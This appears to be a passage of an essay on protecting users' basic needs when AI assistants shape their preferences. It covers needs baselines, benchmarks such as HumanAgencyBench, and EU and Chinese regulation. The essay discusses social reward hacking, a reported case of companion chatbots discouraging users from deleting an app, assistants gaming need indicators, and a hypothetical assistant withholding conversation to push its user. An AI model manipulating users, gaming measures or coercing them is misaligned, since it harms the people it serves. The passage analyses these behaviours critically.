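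Different researchers will lean in different directions, so later groups can correct some of the results, but a single assistant could lean the same way in every group. It might also leave out an objection that only one person made when it writes the summaries that later groups read. The organisers could test for the facilitator's influence by randomly assigning some groups to human facilitators and others to assistants from different developers. If groups run by assistants were twice as likely to decide that people need assistants, the organisers would know they had a problem. If every kind of group reached similar conclusions, they could worry less about the facilitator, though not about the opinions participants brought with them.

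### Capabilities

Amartya Sen's capabilities approach seems not to require judging what Ana wants. It distinguishes functionings, which are things a person does or achieves, from capabilities, which are functionings she could achieve if she chose. Someone who fasts and someone who can't afford food may be equally undernourished, but only the first has the capability to eat well. The approach usually gives capabilities more weight, partly because a government that cared only about functionings might force people to eat vegetables.

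For Ana, this means asking whether she could have company, not whether she has it or wants it. While her colleagues still invite her to dinner, she has that capability, even if she chooses not to use it. Once they stop, she loses it, even if she doesn't mind. This approach fits the common feeling that something went wrong when the invitations ended, without requiring anyone to tell her how to spend her evenings.

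But people have countless capabilities, and most don't matter much. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of being able to buy a fancy sports car. Sen therefore singled out basic capabilities, and Martha Nussbaum listed ten she considered essential to a life with dignity, including affiliation with other people. Whoever draws up such a list has to work out what people require for a decent life. That is much the same task as listing needs, and shaped opinion can affect it in the same ways.

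It is also unclear what Ana is able to do if the assistant has changed her wants but her colleagues still invite her to dinner. She could go if she chose, so she still has the capability, yet she may spend years without company because a product made her lose interest. Defenders of the capability approach can also count some functionings, and give less weight to choices that come from adaptive preferences. They then have to decide which functionings matter whether or not people choose them, and whose choices to discount. This is sometimes easy. An agency that gives a village clean water has no reason to keep a polluted well open just to give people a choice. It is much harder to say that an evening with an assistant is a similarly bad option.

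### Sugden's opportunity criterion

The economist Robert Sugden goes further in refusing to judge what people want. He accepts that their preferences are often inconsistent and change over time, and he doesn't try to correct them. He uses an opportunity criterion, judging an arrangement by how much opportunity it gives people to get whatever they may turn out to want. He thinks a person can regard each of her choices as her own, even if she wanted something different yesterday. He also thinks she can value having more options without knowing which she will take.

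Under the simplest form of the opportunity criterion, one set of options is better than another if it contains everything in the other set and something more. Before she gets the assistant, Ana can go to dinner, phone her sister or go to bed. Afterwards she can do any of these or talk to the assistant, so she has more opportunity. If she uses it every evening, that is up to her, and the criterion doesn't require anyone to decide whether she wants it for the right reasons.

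After a year, Ana can talk to the assistant but can no longer go to dinner. Neither set of options contains the other, so this simple test can't determine whether she has more opportunity than when she started. Someone would have to decide whether dinner matters more than the assistant, and using Ana's current preference to decide would bring back the problem the criterion was meant to avoid. Counting the options doesn't help either, because an app store could offer her forty companion assistants in place of one dinner, and few people would think she was better off.

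Sugden could reply that opportunities depend on what other people are willing to offer, and that Ana's colleagues are free to stop inviting her. This is a good reason not to blame them, but it makes his criterion better suited to deciding when a government should interfere with voluntary exchanges than to deciding whether Ana is badly off. The criterion does give a reason to watch for companies that remove options people used to have, as X did when it hid full threads from people without an account.

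### Evidence that is harder to shape

Since each of these approaches relies on somebody's judgement, it makes sense to base that judgement on evidence that a system can't easily distort. The evidence can still concern outcomes that the system affects. If an app keeps people awake, researchers want their measurements to show it, but the app could distort those measurements by, for example, persuading tired users that they feel fine.

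| Evidence | What researchers could check | What could still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Whether people with little human contact die sooner | Illness may have caused the isolation |
| Sleep | Hours of sleep recorded by a device | Work, children or noise may explain a bad night |
| Skills | How well people do a task without the system | They may try less hard in a test than when it matters |
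| Withdrawal from use | Health and social contact for months after people stop | The first weeks may mostly reflect dependence |
| Comparison with non-users | The same outcomes in people who never used the system | Non-users may be different to begin with |

Mortality is the measure least open to shaping, because nobody's opinion affects whether a person has died, so the English study of isolation and death was more informative than another survey of contentment would have been. But such evidence takes years to collect, and a product may have changed many times by then. It also misses most unmet needs, because they don't kill people.

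Recorded sleep and tests of skill are nearly as hard to shape and much quicker to collect. A doctor may believe she finds growths as well as ever, but her detection rate without the software can show otherwise. For Ana, the equivalent test might be whether she can keep a conversation going with a stranger, which is harder to score. Someone also has to decide which skills matter, because some can be lost with little harm. For example, few people can now navigate by the stars, and this has harmed hardly anyone.

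Withdrawal is useful because it removes at least some of the assistant's influence. Ana's opinion of her year with the assistant is better evidence six months after she gives it up than while she is using it, though her tastes may have changed permanently. How well she sleeps and how often she sees friends after the first bad weeks are even better evidence.

Comparing users with non-users is the method most open to error, unless researchers assign people at random. The UK Government's progress report *Digital Inclusion Action Plan – One Year On* (2026) describes people without internet access and digital skills as paying more for bills and finding it hard to earn more. This may show that they need the internet, but people who aren't online are also often older, disabled or poorer, which could explain some of the difference in earnings. They may pay more partly because companies offer their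 best deals online, in which case other people's use of the internet is hurting them. A comparison could then show that non-users are worse off without showing that the internet has made anyone better off than before.

These kinds of evidence are more convincing together. If people who were randomly given an assistant slept less, saw fewer friends and recovered after giving it up, it would be hard to explain all this by what the assistant had taught them to say. Somebody would still have to decide how much lost sleep or company is too much. A panel could do that after seeing the results, and it should include people who have never used the assistant.

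## Applying a needs baseline to a recommender or an assistant

Suppose a panel has studied the evidence and decided how little company is too little. The developer of Ana's assistant still has to turn that decision into a rule for choosing which version to release. The simplest rule is to satisfy users' preferences as well as possible, provided that no need indicator falls below its threshold. A need indicator is a measurement of how far someone has what they need, such as hours of sleep. Let P(π) be how well a policy π satisfies preferences, Nᵢ(π) the indicator for need i under that policy, and τᵢ the threshold for that need. The developer should then

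*choose the policy π with the highest P(π) among those where Nᵢ(π) ≥ τᵢ for every need i.*

### Three policies for Ana's assistant

Suppose the developer is considering three policies. It scores each from 0 to 10 on how much Ana approves of it and on how much human companionship she has after a year. The threshold for companionship is 5.

| Policy | What the assistant does | Approval | Companionship |
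|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Talks for as long as Ana will stay | 9 | 3 |
| Reminders | Talks freely, but reminds her about invitations | 7 | 6 |
| Short sessions | Stops after half an hour and asks whom she has seen | 6 | 7 |

A developer that maximises approval will pick the open-ended policy, but that policy fails the baseline because 3 is below the threshold of 5. Reminders and short sessions both meet the threshold, so the developer should choose the one Ana prefers, which is reminders, even though short sessions would give her slightly more company. The baseline is therefore less intrusive than a rule that gives people as much of what they need as possible.

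The developer could instead add companionship to the score. If each point of companionship counts for 0.8 points of approval, the totals are 11.4, 11.8 and 11.6, and reminders win again. But if Ana's approval of the open-ended policy rises from 9 to 10, its total becomes 12.4 and it wins, although she has no more company than before. When a developer adds needs to a score, enough satisfied desire can outweigh a deprivation, and a system that shapes desires can supply the extra satisfaction. The baseline rules out the open-ended policy whether Ana's approval is 9 or 10.

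In practice, engineers often enforce a limit through the score. They subtract a penalty for each point of shortfall and raise it until the system stays within the limit. The open-ended policy falls 2 points short on companionship, so when Ana's approval is 9, a penalty just over 1 ranks it below reminders. When her approval is 10, the penalty has to exceed 1.5. The baseline differs from an ordinary weighted score because engineers have to keep raising the penalty for as long as satisfied desire could make up for the shortfall.

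The threshold has to apply to each person, not to the average. If 900 of 1,000 users score 6.5 for companionship and the other 100 score 1.5, the average is 6, which looks adequate even though a tenth of the users are badly isolated.

Suppose the developer's estimates of companionship have a standard error of 1 and the errors are normally distributed. Ana's true score then has about a 16 per cent chance of being below the threshold of 5 with reminders, and about a 2 per cent chance with short sessions. A developer that wants to be 95 per cent sure of meeting the threshold must choose short sessions, the option Ana likes least. More precise estimates would let the developer give her more of what she wants.

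All this depends on how the developer sets the threshold of 5. Suppose the developer asks Ana, after a year of the open-ended policy, how much company is enough. She says she is happy with what she has, so the developer resets the threshold to 3. The open-ended policy now passes. The developer picks it because it has the highest approval, just as it would have with no baseline. If her companionship fell to 2 the following year and she was still content, the threshold could fall again.

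### When no policy reaches the threshold

A housebound man might score 2 for companionship without any assistant, and 3 with the best one available. Under the simple rule, no policy is acceptable, so the developer would have to withdraw a product that does him some good. It would be better to require only that the developer not push anyone below the minimum, since it can't guarantee that everyone reaches it. If N₀ is what the person's indicator would be without the assistant, the rule for the developer becomes

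*N(π) ≥ the smaller of τ and N₀.*

The assistant may then leave this man at 3, but may not reduce him to 1. It may lower someone who would have scored 8 without it to 5, but no further. The state or the first man's neighbours might still owe him the company he lacks.

N₀ is hard to estimate. If most of Ana's city uses assistants, even her neighbours without one may be isolated, and comparing her with them would make N₀ too low. The right comparison is with a city where the product never became popular, which is much harder to observe. The rule would also have to cover sudden changes to an assistant that people have come to rely on.

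A needs baseline is more permissive than a ban on changing people's preferences, one of the rules that Carroll and colleagues considered. Diana's trainer may nudge her into enjoying exercise, because enjoying it doesn't deprive her of anything she needs. But the baseline also permits the feed to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if he stays healthy, keeps his friends and can still think clearly enough to run his life. Anyone who objects to Bob's conversion even when his needs are met will want a rule against deception as well.

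### A fixed list as a privileged reward

Carroll and colleagues call the rule that treats one set of preferences as correct "privileged reward". Their examples include correcting for people's cognitive biases, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. It seems reasonable to regard a fixed list of needs as another case, though Carroll and colleagues don't claim this. A developer that holds Ana's companionship to 5, whether or not she still cares about it, is also applying a standard that stays the same when her preferences change.

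A needs baseline isn't quite a privileged reward, which scores every outcome. The baseline only rules out some outcomes, and the rest are ranked by Ana's preferences. But the two warnings Carroll and colleagues give about the rule still apply.

Whoever chooses the standard makes a value judgement. A needs baseline leaves them less to judge, because they only have to set a minimum for each need, not describe in full how Ana should live. But they still have to decide which needs to include. A developer who listed companionship but not sleep would accept an assistant that kept Ana up until three in the morning, so long as she saw her friends.

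Optimising for the standard can also push people away from it, as happened with Derek's poetry. Suppose Ana's companionship is at 4 and the assistant has to raise it to 5. It reminds her about dinner twice, then refuses to talk until she has phoned a colleague. She goes to a few dinners, resents them, and comes to think of company as a chore. She may then reject the standard, or switch to a rival assistant that doesn't nag, and end up with less company than she started with.

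A threshold partly limits this pressure, because the assistant gains nothing by pushing Ana from 6 to 7. But below the threshold, the rule puts reaching it ahead of all her preferences, so the pressure is greatest when she is most isolated. The developer would therefore have to set the minimum and also limit how the assistant may pursue it. For example, the assistant could tell Ana about the choir and help her write to her colleagues, but not withhold conversation to make her go. If the permitted methods aren't enough, the developer should accept the shortfall and offer her help from someone else.

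### Gamed indicators

In AI safety, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A standard example is a cleaning robot that gets credit for clearing up mess and learns to knock over vases to make more. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to relationships. It defines social reward hacking as an AI system using social and emotional cues to change what a person wants or perceives, raising a short-term measure at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. The measure might be how long conversations last, how much people disclose or how highly they rate the answers. The paper gives flattery as one example and cites a report that chatbots on Replika, a companion app, had discouraged users from deleting the app.

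A system can game an indicator of need, just as it can game measures of engagement and approval. If the indicator for companionship is how many people Ana met last week, an assistant could raise it by sending her to five short coffees with strangers. If it is a loneliness questionnaire, the assistant could persuade her that a nod from the barista is a kind of friendship. Neither would give her anyone to rely on. According to Kirk and colleagues, such effects may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends them, because they are harder to notice than deliberate fraud.

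A recommender can do well on a poor indicator without manipulating anyone. If the Chinese video platform had measured its concern for users' sleep by the number of bedtime reminders it displayed, its campaign would have looked like a success, even though people who were sent reminders used the app more at night. Night-time use would have been a better indicator, and sleep itself better still. The platform would also have to judge the recommender's behaviour over weeks, because the harm builds up over many nights and doesn't come from any single video.

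The developer could keep the indicator out of training and use it only to test finished versions. Training would then not directly reward the assistant for influencing the result. But if the developer tests many versions, bad ones can still pass by luck. If it tests 100 versions that all leave users isolated, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about five will pass. The developer may then release whichever of the five users like best. An outside evaluator could guard against this by retesting the chosen version on new users with a different measure of isolation.

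### Proposals for AI that serves needs

Watkins and Human (2022), in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, call for developers to distinguish what people need from what they want. They argue that without a precise idea of needs, we will get AI that serves people's passing wants and meets their needs only by accident. They also warn that whoever defines needs has power over others, because calling something a need implies there is no alternative. An AI system that decides what a patient needs has much more power than one that only lists treatments.

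Their two articles define needs quite differently. The shorter one defines them as gaps between "desired accomplishments and current achievements", and presents this as an improvement on everyday usage. That definition wouldn't work for a baseline, because Ana would have no gap once she stopped desiring friends. *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022), a longer companion article, instead treats a need as something necessary for a person to be well or function well. In its example, the need is the gap between the nutrition someone requires to function and the nutrition they have. That gap doesn't depend on what they feel like eating.

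Both articles call for measurable needs, but neither provides a measure. Human and Watkins explain that measuring needs means making knowledge about them explicit enough for an AI system to use, which could include interviews and need not produce numbers. They also suggest adding analyses of necessity and sufficiency to the statistical methods common in machine learning, and point to formulas by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's probability of necessity is roughly the chance that a good outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause. This is a useful correction to the way recommenders learn. A developer may find that Ana usually sleeps well after a session, but to know whether she needs the session, the developer has to find out how often she would have slept well without it.

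Kirk and colleagues come closer to saying which needs matter. They define socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI system with human goals while allowing for how the system and the user influence each other. Drawing on self-determination theory, they connect three dilemmas to the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. An assistant that does a task for someone may satisfy them now but leave them less able to do it themselves. One that helps someone make decisions may end up deciding for them. One that relieves loneliness may make the compromises and conflicts of ordinary relationships harder to manage.

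For the first dilemma, they suggest that designers might deliberately make help slower or harder to get, so that people keep their skills. Their article sets out a research agenda and doesn't test anything. It also doesn't say how much competence or company is enough, so a developer could use its list of indicators but would have to find the thresholds elsewhere.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing harm is too modest an aim. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define positive alignment as developing AI systems that actively support human and ecological flourishing while staying safe and cooperative. The definition also requires that these systems allow for different ideas of the good life and let users decide what the system should aim for. They criticize existing safety work as a "floor without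 ceiling", because a model can obey every prohibition and still do little good for anyone.

A needs baseline also sets only a minimum. Its defenders can reply that they deliberately leave everything above it to Ana's preferences, because people disagree much more about what makes a life excellent than about what makes it intolerable. Laukkonen and colleagues would answer that preferences are a poor guide above the minimum too, since people may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to real understanding. They are probably right, but a developer that aims for flourishing has to make many more decisions about how people should live, and they worry themselves that this could become paternalism. They propose letting people choose a system that will hold them to their long-term goals. This works for someone like Diana, who might sign up for nudges while she is energised, but less well for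 Ana, who after a year may choose an assistant that never mentions dinner.

Laukkonen and colleagues want long studies that track whether an assistant helps people grow or makes them dependent. Such studies are slow, so the researchers also suggest using immediate changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness to predict how they will do later. Those changes would be risky indicators of whether people's needs are met, because Ana could feel more connected while seeing fewer people. A more reliable test, which they also suggest, is whether people who complete a task with an assistant also become better at doing it without one.

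### What HumanAgencyBench measures

Developers can already run at least one relevant test, *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025). *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions. This resembles autonomy on Doyal and Gough's list of needs, so the test is perhaps the closest thing available to an indicator for that need.

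The benchmark has six parts, each with 500 messages that an AI model wrote in the role of a user. An assistant answers each message once. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scores each answer, starting from 10 and taking off points for listed faults. The table gives the average scores for 20 assistants as percentages of the maximum.

| Part of the test | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
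| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information the user left out | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Going along with a user's unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim unprompted | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 38.7% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 30.5% |
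| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's boyfriend, say, or financial adviser | 37.2% |

The social boundaries part is the most relevant to Ana. Scores varied widely. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent, for example, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21 per cent, so developers evidently have some control over this behaviour. The behaviour may be fragile, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only assistant that consistently asked clarifying questions, and its score on that part dropped after almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit. The assistants date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current products.

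Two parts of the test reward nearly opposite behaviour. To avoid value manipulation, an assistant should help a user who cares more about palindromic numbers than about money, even if this costs the user money. To maintain social boundaries, it should refuse to be a user's AI boyfriend, even if the user has explained why they want one. Anthropic's assistants did best on social boundaries and worst on value manipulation, which suggests that a general willingness to push back may raise the first score and lower the second. A needs baseline offers a possible reason to treat the two cases differently, since people can do without money they would have spent on something else, but perhaps not without human company. Sturgeon and colleagues don't rely on this reason, and they acknowledge that someone could reasonably think agreeing to the relationship better supports the user's agency.

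People disagree about such cases too. When 468 people rated a sample of the answers, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The o3 model's agreement with the average person was higher, at 0.58. So the scoring isn't arbitrary, but it reflects one contestable view of what supports agency.

The test's main limitation for a needs baseline is that it scores what an assistant writes, not what happens to its users. An assistant could decline to be Ana's boyfriend, warn her about emotional dependence and still be such good company that she stops seeing her colleagues. Sturgeon and colleagues expect many effects on agency to be too subtle and gradual for a test like theirs. A developer could sensibly use the test to reject an assistant before release, but a good score would not show that the assistant keeps its users above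 a threshold.

### Manipulation in Europe and emotional dependence in China

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of influence since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely.

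These bans depend on both harm and something close to consent, since people can't properly consent to what they have been tricked into. Neither mentions needs. If the developer tricked Ana into paying a few pounds for an upgrade, the harm would probably not be significant, so Article 5 would not apply, though ordinary consumer law might. If an honest, patient assistant left her without friends, the harm could be serious, but the developer would not have used a forbidden technique. A needs baseline would cover the second case but not the first. The ban on exploiting vulnerability might help Ana if a newcomer's loneliness counts as a social situation, but it is not clear that it does.

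Five Chinese government bodies published rules specifically for AI companions in April 2026, amid rapid growth in companion apps, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, says they cover services that imitate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. They would cover Ana's assistant if she lived there, but not an ordinary video feed. Article 5, by contrast, can apply to any AI system, including a recommender.

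Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that the rules' official aims are to promote the industry's healthy development, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's legitimate rights and interests. These aims don't mention needs. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes the central risk as "anthropomorphic inducement", meaning that a system's human-like manner draws people in. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the rules.

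The Chinese rules, like Article 5, seem to rest mainly on harm. Unlike Article 5, they treat dependence itself as a danger, even where nobody has deceived the user. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 13 of the Chinese rules requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them, and Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers can be liable if they don't comply.

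The right to exit protects something like continuing consent, since people who can leave easily have more say in whether they stay. But an exit button doesn't give Ana other company, and neither article sets a minimum amount of company she should have.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) say that companion services meet people's *xuqiu* (which can mean either "need" or "demand") for emotional companionship. They criticise the rules for relying on a single standard to identify vulnerable groups, and would also consider a person's mental condition. This would bring the law closer to a needs baseline, because providers would have to consider how each user is doing. 董 and 汪 also want a risk assessment before a service is released. That could catch an assistant designed to discourage users from leaving, but would probably miss one that is harmless for a month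 and isolates people over a year.
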